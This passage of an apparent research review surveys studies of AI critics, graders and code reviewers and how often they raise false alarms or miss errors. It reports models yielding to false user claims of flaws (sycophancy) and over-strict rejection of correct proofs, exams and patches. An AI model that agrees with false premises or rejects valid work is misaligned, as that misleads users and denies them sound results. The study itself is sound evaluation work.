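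Recent models varied in how often they accepted the false assertion. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 70% of the original questions valid, compared with 58% for Claude Opus 5.5, 32% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.5% for the largest Qwen3.5 model. All of them had the option to answer that a question was valid, but that option was not enough to prevent false alarms.

Lin and colleagues hold that a model's verdict should depend only on the question and the database, even when the user says the question is flawed. This standard suits a critic better than one that gives weight to the user's claim, since someone who asks a model to find the bug often doesn't know whether there is one. One could still defend the models on the grounds that a user's assertion is evidence, since it is sensible to look harder and give the claim some weight when a colleague says that a question is flawed.

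The stronger prompts also changed how models failed. Lin and colleagues classified 8,000 failures by what the model did to make a question seem answerable. With no warning, 81% of failures involved an unsupported assumption, such as silently taking "person" to mean "actor". When the prompt asserted a flaw, this fell to 31%, while the share in which the model treated partial evidence from the database as conclusive rose from 1.5% to 58%. These percentages are shares of a smaller total under the strongest prompt, because models missed far fewer flaws.

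### Asking for another round

A user can also ask for a second review. In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 programs, technical documents and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. On average, a single review found 2.6 of the errors and made 5.2 false reports. In one version, the reviewer then asked questions, another session answered as the author, and a new session reviewed the work again with the exchange provided. The second round added 0.37 real findings and 3.24 false ones per item.

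Song attributes this to pressure on the reviewer to find something new after the real errors have run out, but nearly half of the planted errors were still undiscovered after the first round. In another version, the second reviewer saw only the original work and didn't know about the first review, so it had no reason to look for anything new. It did even worse, adding 4.47 false findings and 0.43 real ones.

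A simpler explanation is that every review contains several false reports. If these vary more from one review to the next than the real findings do, they add up when reviews are combined. The count of false reports may also be too high, because Song treated any finding that did not match a planted error as false, and the work may have contained other errors.

There seem to be no controlled tests of some common instructions, such as demanding a fixed number of issues or telling the model to act as a hostile reviewer. If a program has two bugs and the user asks for five, the model must refuse, invent three or fill the list with nitpicks, and a good test would count each of these separately. Lin and colleagues let models declare a question valid but did not compare prompts with and without that option, so the effect of explicitly offering "no problems found" was not measured in their study either.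 Advice about these prompts therefore rests on analogy with the experiments above.

### When the work comes with an account of its own checking

A model's threshold can also change when its instructions stay the same. Chen and colleagues told all five models in their restaurant experiment to act as independent quality-control reviewers and verify claims against the evidence, because the assistant is sometimes wrong. They varied the assistant's account of how it reached its recommendation, which they call a procedural trace.

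In one of the 19 tasks, a user wants a French restaurant in Nashville that meets criteria for budget, food and service. The reviewing model receives a list of four restaurants with their price levels, seven excerpts from customer reviews, and a recommendation. The correct recommendation is Le Sel, and the flawed one is Chateau West, which is too expensive. In one excerpt, a customer complains about an $80 meal at Chateau West.

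Chen and colleagues used four levels of trace:

- **None:** the recommendation appears alone.
- **Concise:** a four-step summary says that the assistant read the criteria, checked the candidates and chose the best match.
- **Detailed:** the assistant goes through the criteria one at a time and asserts that the restaurant satisfies each.
- **Flawed verification:** the assistant also claims to have re-examined one criterion and confirmed it. In the flawed recommendations, this is the criterion that the restaurant violates.

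The traces came from templates and contained no new evidence. Chen and colleagues also varied whether each review excerpt named the restaurant it described. Without the names, the reviewing model could not connect any of the seven excerpts to a candidate. Each model judged every combination three times, which produced 4,551 usable judgments.

The models caught at least 99% of the flawed recommendations on average at every trace level, and 98% of these rejections named the criterion that the restaurant had actually violated. A confident account of checking did not fool them. However, it made three of the five models reject many more correct recommendations:

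| Model | Unlabelled excerpts, no trace | Unlabelled excerpts, flawed verification | Labelled excerpts, no trace | Labelled excerpts, flawed verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

With unlabelled excerpts, the other two models also rose, Claude Opus 4.6 from 22% to 30% and Claude Opus 4.7 from 26% to 37%, but these increases are too small to distinguish from no effect. Neither model showed a clear trend with labelled excerpts. Because both come from Anthropic, the comparison cannot establish that frontier models in general are resistant.

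The length of the trace does not fully explain the effect. Most of the increase came between the concise and detailed levels, and the flawed-verification trace was even longer but produced no further increase on average. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models were reacting to the claims of verification.

They also classified the models' reasons for all 934 false alarms. For unlabelled excerpts, about 60% of the reasons were that the restaurant could not be identified. This is a fair complaint, since a reviewer who doesn't know which restaurant an excerpt describes cannot confirm the quality of its food or service. Labelling the excerpts eliminated this complaint and cut false alarms from 592 to 342.

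But rejections for a different reason, that no review positively confirmed a criterion, rose from roughly 60 to roughly 170. Some models may have swapped one justification for another, so the stated reasons are weak evidence of what caused the rejections.

The confidence scores of Qwen3-Next, the most affected model, were almost no help in spotting its mistakes. They averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. Gemma's confidence was about 16 points lower when it was wrong.

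Chen and colleagues estimate that the extra suspicion is worthwhile only if a miss is at least about fifteen times as bad as a false alarm. They base this on the results with unlabelled excerpts. For 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed, they project seven misses and 195 false alarms without a trace, and no misses and 300 false alarms with the detailed trace. The trace thus prevents seven misses but adds 105 false alarms, or fifteen for each miss prevented. The projection rests on only about four misses in 285 judgments, so the true ratio could be quite different.

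The calculation also depends on errors being easy to find. Evidence of the violation was always in view, and even without a trace the models caught almost every error, so making them more suspicious could hardly improve detection. Suspicion might be worth more if errors were well hidden, which Chen and colleagues did not test.

### Agreement, unclear standards or training?

The simplest explanation for inflated criticism is that models agree with what the user appears to believe. *FramingQA* (2026) distinguishes two ways this could happen. A model may yield to social pressure, or it may reason in good faith from a false presupposition in the question. Lin and colleagues' results fit either explanation, as do Tawhid's (2026) in *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts*. In that study of "code smells", patterns that suggest poor design, misleading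 prompts changed up to 72% of decisions, and in the worst cases models went along with false premises more than 90% of the time.

A tendency to agree cannot explain Chen and colleagues' results, though. Their traces contained arguments that the recommendation was right, so an agreeable model should have accepted more recommendations, but the models rejected more.

Other evidence also suggests that models don't simply agree when told there is a problem. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models to audit C and C++ functions with notes in the style of a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. Some notes falsely claimed that a repaired function lacked the safety check that the repair had added. These false alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of eleven model configurations. Deepseek-chat judged 79% of the repaired functions correctly with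 the false notes, compared with 67% when it saw true notes about the same operations. It typically found the check on the line in question and dismissed the warning.

The same model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false reassurances, which claimed that a vulnerable function contained the missing check. When Liu and Gao asked it to verify the notes one by one, it also rejected 45% of the true concerns, so good judgment does not fully explain its resistance to alarms.

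Specific claims may be safer than general ones because a model can verify them. A model told that a particular line lacks a check can look at that line, but to refute a claim that something is wrong somewhere, it would have to rule out every possible flaw. This could explain why Liu and Gao's models resisted false alarms while Lin and colleagues' models often accepted them, but neither study compared the two kinds of claim on the same items.

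A general claim that code is vulnerable does not always make models raise more false alarms. When Shahriar and colleagues told models that an automated analysis had marked the code as vulnerable, Claude Sonnet 4.6's false-alarm rate rose from 63% to 84%, but GPT-5.2's fell from 86% to 78%.

Another explanation is that the critic and the person scoring it apply different standards. Requirements are often incomplete, and a reviewer has to decide which unstated ones matter. Jin and Chen found models citing requirements that the task did not contain, which could be invention or a reasonable guess about what the user would want. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) gives stronger support for reasonable guessing. It classified 27 rejections of correct patches by AI code reviewers. In 18 cases the reviewer had found a real defect that the project's official fix shared, and in another five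 it had found a real defect outside the issue being fixed. Only one rejection alleged a defect that did not occur, so outright invention was clearly rare. The figure of five is uncertain because the raters agreed poorly on which defects fell outside the issue.

Open requests for problems are especially vague about what counts as one. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model looked for flaws in medical prediction models by querying them. It reported an average of 17.3 problems for prediction models with no planted flaw and 10.0 for those with one. The count varied widely by type of prediction model, from 1.5 problems per run for logistic regressions, whose predictions change smoothly, to 22.5 for a type whose predictions move in steps. Of the reports that could be checked, 60% failed the check, often because they described behaviour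 at a single cut-off or for a single kind of patient. The language model was apparently reporting features it noticed, whether or not they mattered.

An instruction to look for problems can reduce false reports if it defines the problem narrowly. *One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (2025) tested how well six models detected bugs in code. Without further context, several of them, including Llama 4, tended to label code as buggy. When the prompt included a specific security rule, Llama 4 reached a precision of 92.2%.

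Training may also make models too ready to report problems, even before a prompt asks for them. A training process that rewards critiques for naming flaws and hardly penalizes false claims will favour models that report too many. The wide differences between models given the same prompt are consistent with this. With Shahriar and colleagues' neutral prompt, DeepSeek V3.1 flagged 28% of safe functions and Llama 4 flagged 91%. But those models also differ in ability, data and design, so the result does not show that rewards caused the gap.

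Under Lin and colleagues' first prompt, the models missed two thirds of the flaws and wrote queries for almost every question, which is also hard to reconcile with a general habit of finding fault. If training does create such a habit, it must depend on the model being asked to review. Testing that would require versions of the same model that differ only in how training rewarded their criticism.

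## Are model graders and referees too harsh or too lenient?

Asking a model to review work does not reliably make it harsh. In some experiments model judges approve almost everything, and in others they reject most of the valid work. Whether judges are too harsh or too lenient depends on the task, the model and what the model is given, which may be a finished piece of work, a reference answer or only a description of the task.

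### Judges that approve bad feedback

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found that model judges were far too lenient. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, and the same models then judged each piece of feedback as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled all of the nearly 6,000 pieces of feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% invalid. Most of the invalid pieces made incorrect suggestions, and 91 referred to code that wasn't in the student's program.

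Most of the judges recognised over 96% of the valid items but under 25% of the invalid ones. More than a quarter of the invalid items got past all 14 judges.

A model that checks another model's complaints about a student's work can add to overcriticism by being too lenient and letting false ones reach the student.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least lenient judge. It caught 53.5% of the invalid items but approved only 83.8% of the valid ones. Its sensitivity (d') works out at about 1.1, the same as for a more typical judge that catches 25% of invalid items and approves 96% of valid ones, so it was no better at telling good feedback from bad. It rejected items on less evidence, with a criterion (c) of about 0.45, compared with 1.2 for the typical judge.

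The prompt may have contributed to the leniency. It attributed the feedback to a teaching assistant and included the teaching assistant's corrected program, though it also warned that the feedback might be invalid. Jain and colleagues did not test prompts that described the source of the feedback differently.

### Correcting for a lenient judge

Developers often use a judge to estimate how much of a model's output is valid. A lenient judge makes this estimate too high, but the error is predictable if one knows the judge's habits. Let g be the share of a model's feedback that is valid, a the share of valid items that the judge approves, and r the share of invalid items that it rejects. Then:

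approval rate = g × a + (1 − g) × (1 − r)

Suppose a judge approves 96% of valid feedback and rejects 25% of invalid feedback. If 90% of the feedback is valid, the judge approves 93.9% of all feedback. If only 80% is valid, it still approves 91.8%. The share of valid feedback can be calculated from the approval rate, but because a ten-point drop in that share lowers the approval rate by only 2.1 points, a one-point error in the approval rate shifts the estimate by nearly five points.

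Jain and colleagues reduce this problem by fitting all the models together. Pairing 14 judges with 14 feedback writers gives 196 approval rates. From these, the method estimates 42 unknowns: one g for each writer, and an a and an r for each judge. It searches for values that reproduce the approval rates and stay close to the values known from human labels. It gives the most weight to r, where the judges are weakest.

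With no human labels, the largest error in g was 15.8 percentage points. Labels for one writer reduced it to about the level of the best voting scheme, 2.8 points, and labels for five reduced it to 1.2. The last figure looks somewhat better than it should, because calibrating on five writers leaves only one for testing, so 1.2 is an average of single errors rather than the largest of six.

Labelling also took a lot of expert time, about 200 hours for five of the six labelled writers. The method estimates how much of a model's feedback is invalid but doesn't identify which items are, so it cannot remove a false complaint. It also assumes that a judge's error rates stay the same from one writer to another. Li's experiment with 35 versions of a coding agent gives reason to doubt this, because the judges' error rates changed with the agent.

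Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, found similar leniency in models that judge whether an agent has completed a web, computer or robotics task. Some of these judges detected only half of the failures. When the judge described what success should look like before seeing the agent's attempt, failure detection rose by up to 25 points and accuracy by up to 14. This suggests that judges are less lenient when they set their expectations in advance.

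### Why a written check can be stricter

A model that writes an executable check has to specify in advance everything a solution must satisfy. In *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 19 models wrote programs to accept or reject solutions to 222 tasks. Each task required calling software functions, changing a simulated setting such as a bank, or fixing bugs. The models could invent solutions to test their checks on, but they did not see the 1,566 valid and 3,427 invalid solutions used for scoring.

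Depending on the model, the checks accepted 21% to 70% of the valid solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of the invalid ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall result, accepting 67.4% of the valid solutions and rejecting 94.6% of the invalid ones. Explicit rejections, which are the false alarms, made up 57% to 100% of the failures on valid solutions, depending on the model. The other failures occurred because the check crashed or ran out of time.

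A judge that reads a solution can assess whether the task allows an unusual approach, but a programmed check can reject a valid approach that its author didn't anticipate. The simplest example is comparing short answers with a reference answer. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), exact matching rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. A looser rule rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted two wrong ones.

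One of Yin and colleagues' tasks was to handle a bank customer's request to close a credit card. The model wrote a check that listed the permitted operations but left out a read-only query about the customer's past disputes. The task allowed this query and all nine valid solutions used it, so the check rejected them all. In a shopping task, another check counted office items by keyword. The keywords did not include headphones, so the check counted two items instead of three and also rejected all nine valid solutions.

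A single mistaken condition can make a check useless. In the records of nine models, 88% to 96% of false rejections came from checks that rejected every solution to their task. These checks also inflate the models' rejection rates for invalid solutions. The harshness is not mainly due to the unusual solutions that Yin and colleagues deliberately included, because these checks also rejected the ordinary reference solution.

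Yin and colleagues traced 16 faulty checks to see why the models' own tests had not exposed the fault. In eight cases, the model had tested only solutions that its mistaken condition happened to allow. In the other eight, no valid solution had ever passed, but the model submitted the check anyway. The researchers chose these cases to explain known failures, so the even split is weak evidence of how common each problem is.

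Yin and colleagues did not have the same models judge the solutions by reading them, so the contrast with models that judge this way rests on comparisons between studies. Models that judge by reading can also be strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. It rejected 15% of the answers that people considered correct and accepted only 3% of those they considered wrong. Some of the rejected answers were consistent with the facts but less specific than the grader required.

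### Mathematical proofs

A proof verifier has to judge the reasoning as well as the conclusion. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 888 model-written proofs that mathematicians checked. The test is also called VerifierBench, but it is unrelated to Yin and colleagues' benchmark.

The mathematicians read each proof to the end. They recorded the first fatal error, which breaks the argument, and any earlier errors that a minor correction would fix. A model's complaint counts as false if it concerns a step the mathematicians did not mark, gives a reason that does not match theirs, or has no support in the proof's text. Steps after the first fatal error are an exception, since the mathematicians did not have to mark errors there. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, makes these comparisons, and it agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time.

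By this rule, a real error that the mathematicians overlooked counts as a false complaint. But the standard favors strict verifiers in other cases, because a proof counts as correct only if the mathematicians found no errors at all. A verifier can therefore reject a proof over a slip in notation and still be scored as right.

The verdicts alone give the following rates. The last two columns are calculated from them, with rejection as the "yes" response:

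| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 21.1% | 26.7% | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.9% | 29.4% | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 51.0% | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6% | 62.1% | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.1% | 35.0% | 0.8 | 0.0 |

GPT-5.5 rejected about six times as many correct proofs as Claude Opus 4.8, but the two models were about equally good at telling correct proofs from flawed ones. They differed in how much evidence it took for them to reject a proof. Of the five models, only GPT-5.2 was clearly worse at telling correct proofs from flawed ones.

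Kong and colleagues examined 95 correct proofs that GPT-5.5 had rejected and classed 94 of the rejections as over-strict. The model had treated conventional omissions, equivalent formulations and harmless choices of notation as serious errors. These objections are closer to nitpicks than to invented faults. The prompt's instruction to judge conservatively when a step lacked justification may have contributed, but Claude Opus 4.8 rejected very few correct proofs with the same prompt.

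The models' reasons were less reliable than their verdicts. When a verifier correctly rejects a flawed proof, it gets full credit for finding all the errors that matter, three quarters for finding the fatal error with some omissions or minor false claims, and half if its reasons are poor. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs but scored 55.1 out of 100 on them, an average credit of about 0.75 per correct rejection. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected far fewer flawed proofs but averaged about 0.92 because its reasons were usually better.

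These rates may not hold for ordinary proofs. Kong and colleagues favoured proofs on which another model had given conflicting verdicts in repeated checks, so the set is harder than a typical one.

### Exams, homework and essays

Studies of student work usually compare a model's marks with a human's, and small changes to the instructions can move the model's marks far from the human ones. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, had models grade a computer-vision exam taken by 570 students. Two people had also marked every script, and their marks differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35. The best model came within 1.64 points of the average of the two human marks.

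Habibullah and colleagues then added a short preamble describing the model as a harsh teaching assistant. For 14 of 17 open-weight models, the average error rose to eight points or more. Llama 3.1 8B and a Mistral model gave every student zero or close to it. Two instructions caused most of the added error: to award the minimum defensible score and to "never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly". The word "harsh" itself had little effect.

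The same preamble improved marking by seven of the 17 models on a machine-learning exam from another course, because most models had been marking that exam too generously. On average, Gemini Flash-Lite marked the computer-vision exam 1.78 points too low with a reference solution and 3.30 points too high without one.

Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, found that a more generous prompt reduced the error of all six models they tested on a discrete mathematics exam. But they wrote this prompt after seeing that their first one was too harsh, and they had only about 28 scripts. The generous prompt also did not always help the models separate strong students from weak ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average error on the exam total fell from 12.7 points to 8.0, but its totals' correlation with the human totals fell from 0.58 to 0.34.

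A model's low marks can also mean that the human graders missed errors. *Teaching Astronomy with Large Language Models* (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash both marked ten students' homework more harshly than human graders did. A question-by-question comparison showed that most of Claude's extra deductions were for real errors that the human graders had overlooked, such as transposed matrices. Gemini more often penalised superficial matters, including acceptable graph design choices.

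In one example from the course, the student had all the numbers right but received half marks for leaving out the derivation. This deduction is defensible because the question had asked students to show their work. Older models sometimes made such deductions even when the question had not asked for this. In *MathEDU* (2025), GPT-3.5 often marked correct answers wrong because the student had skipped steps.

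Feedback on programming assignments can also be too harsh or too lenient. *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* (2026) examined messages that students had voted poor. In twelve of them, the model criticized code that followed the course's examples, and in seven it found nothing wrong with programs that failed their tests.

On the same assignment, a model can be too harsh on strong essays and too lenient on weak ones. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) had 18 open-weight models mark 1,000 school essays from 1 to 6. Twelve models marked lower than people on average and the other six did not, with average differences from −0.49 to +0.28 points. But every model gave marks that were too close to the middle of the scale. Essays that people gave a 6 received 4.00 on average, and essays that people gave a 1 received 2.15.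 Only ten essays had a human mark of 6, but the pattern was similar across the scale. Kimi K2.6 showed the same pattern even though it had almost no average bias (−0.01).

Some of the apparent harshness toward good essays may come from the human markers. Their marks had a correlation of 0.73 with essay length, compared with 0.42 for the typical model. The typical model marked the longest fifth of the essays 0.78 points lower than people did, and the shortest fifth 0.52 points higher. Measuring agreement with human marks can't establish whether people rewarded length for its own sake or the models undervalued the development that a longer essay allows.

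*Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs* (2026) found no consistent tendency toward strictness or leniency by model or question. Most disagreements arose because the models misread the handwriting.

### Scientific papers

A referee has to find errors without a marking scheme in a text that may run to tens of thousands of words. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test called SPOT, built from 83 papers containing 91 errors that their authors had acknowledged. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, found 21.1% of the errors with a precision of 6.1%. These figures imply roughly four reported errors per paper, nearly all of which counted as false.

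A reported error counted as true only if it matched a known error in both location and description, so a report of any other real error would count as false. Son and colleagues thought this was very unlikely to matter, based on case studies of the models' output. Experts who examined it found mistakes like those of students who misunderstand the material, and saw that models struggled when a paper did not spell out its derivations.

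Models have since become much better at finding such errors. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 29 errors in equations and proofs from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. The model found 16 in a single pass. Google's tool, which divides the paper among several reviewing agents and merges their reports, found 26. These results are not directly comparable with o3's, because they cover errors that are easier to verify and use a more flexible matching rule.

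Jayaram and colleagues give no precision figure, and every paper in the test contained a known error, so the result doesn't show how often the tool finds fault with a sound paper. Their surveys of authors are more informative. Google offered an earlier version of the tool to authors before they submitted to two computer science conferences. Over 90% of those who answered found the feedback mostly or very helpful, but only 56% at one conference and 65% at the other called it mostly or entirely factual. False claims that a proof was wrong were among the most common complaints. The tool reviewed over 4,700 papers and only 857 authors answered, so their views may differ from those of the rest.

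### One model, several directions

Several models appear in more than one of these studies, and whether they are too harsh or too lenient depends on the task. When Claude Opus 4.8 read proofs itself, it missed 62% of the flawed ones, but the checks it wrote let through only 14% of invalid solutions. The table compares how five models judged good work, and the last column gives the average difference between their essay marks and human marks.

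| Model | Correct proofs rejected | Valid solutions not accepted by its checks | Essay marks (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6% | 32.3% | not tested |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.9% | 34.5% | +0.28 |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.5% | 31.9% | +0.10 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 19.2% | 47.5% | −0.01 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.8% | not tested | −0.38 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro marked essays the most generously of the 18 models, yet it rejected more than a fifth of correct proofs. gpt-oss-120b showed the opposite pattern, harsher on essays and more lenient on proofs. The studies used different prompts and reasoning settings, so the kind of task doesn't fully explain these differences, but they make it hard to call any of these models harsh or lenient in general.

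A model's verdict can also contradict its own explanation. Jin and Chen found GPT-4o rejecting programs and then writing explanations that read like approvals. Habibullah and colleagues found a similar mismatch in exam marking. They read the explanations from two of the runs with the harsh preamble, which told the model to withhold credit. In 20% and 43% of the submissions that scored zero, the explanation listed partial credit that the student had earned under the marking scheme.

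The opposite mismatch would be a referee that gives generous scores but lists faults that don't exist. We can't tell from SPOT or Google's tool whether this happens, because neither includes a score. The astronomy homework shows how it could happen. In the example with the missing derivation, the model also listed a confusion over terminology and deducted zero points for it. That complaint was accurate, but a model could list a false one in the same way without lowering the score.

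A halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences the marks for separate qualities, could also link a referee's scores to its complaints. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tests for this effect in language models that mark essays. If it extends to written comments, a referee that scores a paper highly should also report fewer faults in it. Testing this would require scores and complaints for the same papers, with someone checking each complaint.

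Rangel and Davalos used 100 human-marked essays to adjust the models' scores. When they combined the scores with essay length, the results agreed with human markers about as closely as the markers agreed with each other. This kind of adjustment changes the mark a student receives, but it does not remove false criticism from the comments.

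## How many false reports do deployed reviewers produce?

Deployed reviewers work on code whose faults nobody has listed, so their comments can't be checked against a list of known faults. Companies and researchers instead count how often developers act on the comments, or ask experts or other models to check them. Estimates of the share of bad comments range from under 1% to over 60%, largely because studies differ on what makes a comment bad.

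### What developers' responses can show

*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* covers two years of CodeRabbit comments in 239 GitHub projects. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments they replied to, discussed 7.3% and rejected 56.3%. They rejected 35.8% of the comments about functional defects and 25.1% of those about maintainability as invalid, a category that includes false, redundant and out-of-scope comments.

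However, developers replied to only 31,073 of the 332,693 comments, or about 9%. The rejection rate is too high for comments in general if developers fix obvious bugs without replying and write back only when they disagree, but too low if they ignore the worst comments.

Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, instead measured how often developers marked discussions as resolved on GitHub. They collected 54,713 comments from three reviewers on pull requests (changes that a developer proposes to merge into a project). Developers resolved 72.9% of the comments from Copilot, 67.2% from Cursor and 54.8% from Codex.

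It would be a mistake to treat the rest as false alarms. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 unresolved discussions in which a developer had replied, and sorted them by what the reply said:

| Developer's response | Discussions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the comment | 114 | 24% |
| The code is that way on purpose | 112 | 24% |
| The comment is incorrect | 67 | 14% |
| Disagreed with or questioned the comment | 39 | 8% |
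| Needs more discussion | 36 | 8% |
| Passed the work to someone else or to an agent | 31 | 7% |
| Put it off until later | 25 | 5% |
| Acceptable trade-off | 19 | 4% |
| The code already deals with this | 12 | 3% |
| Low value | 11 | 2% |
| Unclassified | 4 | 1% |

The clearest false alarms are the 67 incorrect comments and the 12 about problems the code already handled, which together make up 17% of the discussions. In one of those 12, the developer pointed out that the supposedly missing check was four lines above. Some of the 39 disputed ("unresolved") comments were probably false too, but nearly a quarter of them had persuaded the developer.

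An accepted comment isn't necessarily right, either. A developer can mark a discussion as resolved without changing anything, or make a harmless change to satisfy a mistaken reviewer. Convenience also affects acceptance. Cynthia and colleagues counted a comment as useful if a person resolved it or said they had dealt with it. By that measure, 75.5% of comments with a ready-made code edit were useful, compared with 64.6% of those without one. The rate was highest, at 83.7%, for the small group of comments that gave no explanation, which were mostly about documentation, layout and naming. A reviewer could therefore get a high acceptance rate by posting nitpicks that take one click to fix.

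Developers leave some human comments unaddressed too, so even a good reviewer should not expect them to act on every comment. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis in which developers addressed 60% of comments from people and between 0.9% and 19.2% of comments from automated reviewers.

### OpenAI's Codex reviewer

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account from a company that sells a reviewer. It describes a code reviewer trained as part of OpenAI's Codex models. The reviewer checks every pull request inside OpenAI, and by October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 a day from outside. When it comments on code at OpenAI, the author changes the code in 52.7% of cases. Over 80% of the reactions users leave on its comments are positive.

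Neither figure measures precision. The 52.7% of comments that led to a code change may include some that asked for changes the code did not need, and the other 47.3% must include some correct ones that the author postponed or thought unimportant. Codex often helps write the change, which makes a comment easier to accept. The reactions come only from people who chose to leave one.

The 52.7% is close to the 54.8% that Cynthia and colleagues found for Codex in open-source projects. This is only mild independent support, because one figure counts code changes and the other resolved discussions.

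The reviewer commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex, and developers acted on 46% of those comments, compared with 53% for comments on code that people had written. Trębacz and colleagues take this to mean that the reviewer is about equally effective on both. The gap could come from more false alarms on Codex's code, or from developers caring less about code they didn't write.

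OpenAI also had experienced software engineers judge comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. Given a default prompt and only the changed lines, GPT-5 found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. When Trębacz and colleagues let it read the whole repository and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for review made its comments less likely to be incorrect or unimportant.

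Access to the repository plausibly helps because many false alarms concern something outside the changed lines, such as a check that another function already performs. A reviewer with access can look for that check, instead of having to guess or stay silent because it sees only the change.

Expert judgments are also an imperfect standard. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about the same work, Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers found it hard to tell whether a comment was correct when the code wasn't theirs. Trębacz had the same trouble even with familiar code, and once took an hour to realize that a seemingly wrong comment was right. A developer who spends a minute on each comment will dismiss some correct ones and report them as false alarms.

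### When is a comment worth making?

Trębacz and colleagues don't aim for a particular false-alarm rate. They want the reviewer to make the comments that score highest on this formula:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Someone has to check each comment whether it is right or wrong, so the effort of checking is counted in full, without weighting it by the probability that the comment is wrong. The harm from a false alarm is any further damage, such as an unnecessary change or a loss of trust in the reviewer.

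Suppose that checking a comment takes 10 minutes and that a false alarm costs another 20. If a real bug would cost two hours to deal with later, a comment with a 50% chance of being right is worth 60 − 10 − 10 = 40 minutes. The value is zero when

P(correct) = (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

which in this case is 30/140, or about 21%. The threshold depends heavily on how serious the problem is:

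| Problem | Cost saved if the comment is right | Chance of being right needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Typo in a code comment | 5 minutes | never worth it |
| Ordinary bug | 2 hours | 21% |
| Bug that causes an outage | 16 hours | 3% |

No single precision target suits both typo comments and outage warnings. Checking the typo comment takes five minutes longer than the comment saves, even when it is certain to be right. Trębacz and colleagues likewise say that correct comments on style can have negative value. But a warning about a possible outage can be worthwhile even if it is wrong more than nine times in ten.

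Users can change a reviewer's threshold for reporting faults with written guidelines. Trębacz and colleagues tested guidelines ranging from "report only serious faults you are sure about" to "report everything you can find". The strictest guidelines gave higher precision and lower recall than the most permissive ones. GPT-5.1-Codex, with access to the repository, had higher precision and recall than GPT-5. In signal detection terms, the guidelines changed the criterion, while the better model and its repository access improved sensitivity.

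When a team loosens its guidelines, it should check the precision of the extra comments rather than the overall precision. Suppose strict guidelines produce 30 comments, of which 24 are right, and looser ones produce 50, of which 28 are right. Only 4 of the 20 extra comments are right, and that 20% is just below the break-even point. With the times given above, the extra comments lose the team 40 minutes, even though the overall precision is still 56%, which seems high enough for ordinary bugs.

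The formula needs a good estimate of the chance that a comment is right, and models don't always have one. In Chen and colleagues' restaurant experiment, the most suspicious model was about equally confident in its false alarms and its correct acceptances. The chance also depends on the base rate of errors, so guidelines that work well on new code may produce too many false alarms on thoroughly tested code.

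OpenAI gave up some recall for higher precision in its deployed reviewer, because developers stop using a reviewer that makes too many false reports. It accepts lower precision for higher recall in the automated checks it uses in training, where no developer has to read the reports.

### Benchmarks made from real pull requests

Some researchers run reviewers on old pull requests and have a model judge the comments. This avoids relying on busy developers, but the results depend heavily on the judge and on what counts as a false report.

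*CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tests reviewers on 174 pull requests, each of which introduced a bug that developers later fixed. The reviewer sees the original pull request, and a judge classifies each of its comments as identifying the known bug, making a valid suggestion about something else, or noise. GPT-5.2 found 27% of the known bugs in a single pass. Its precision was 3.6% if only comments that identify the known bug count as correct, but 83.6% of its comments were useful if valid suggestions count too.

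Neither figure is precision in the ordinary sense. The 3.6% is calculated by counting reports of any other real bug in the pull request as false, and the 83.6% includes nitpicks. The remaining 16.4% is closer to a false-report rate, but it also includes comments that are true but insignificant.

Pereira and colleagues released a second version in November, *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), in which three models judged the same comments independently. The table gives the share that each judge called noise:

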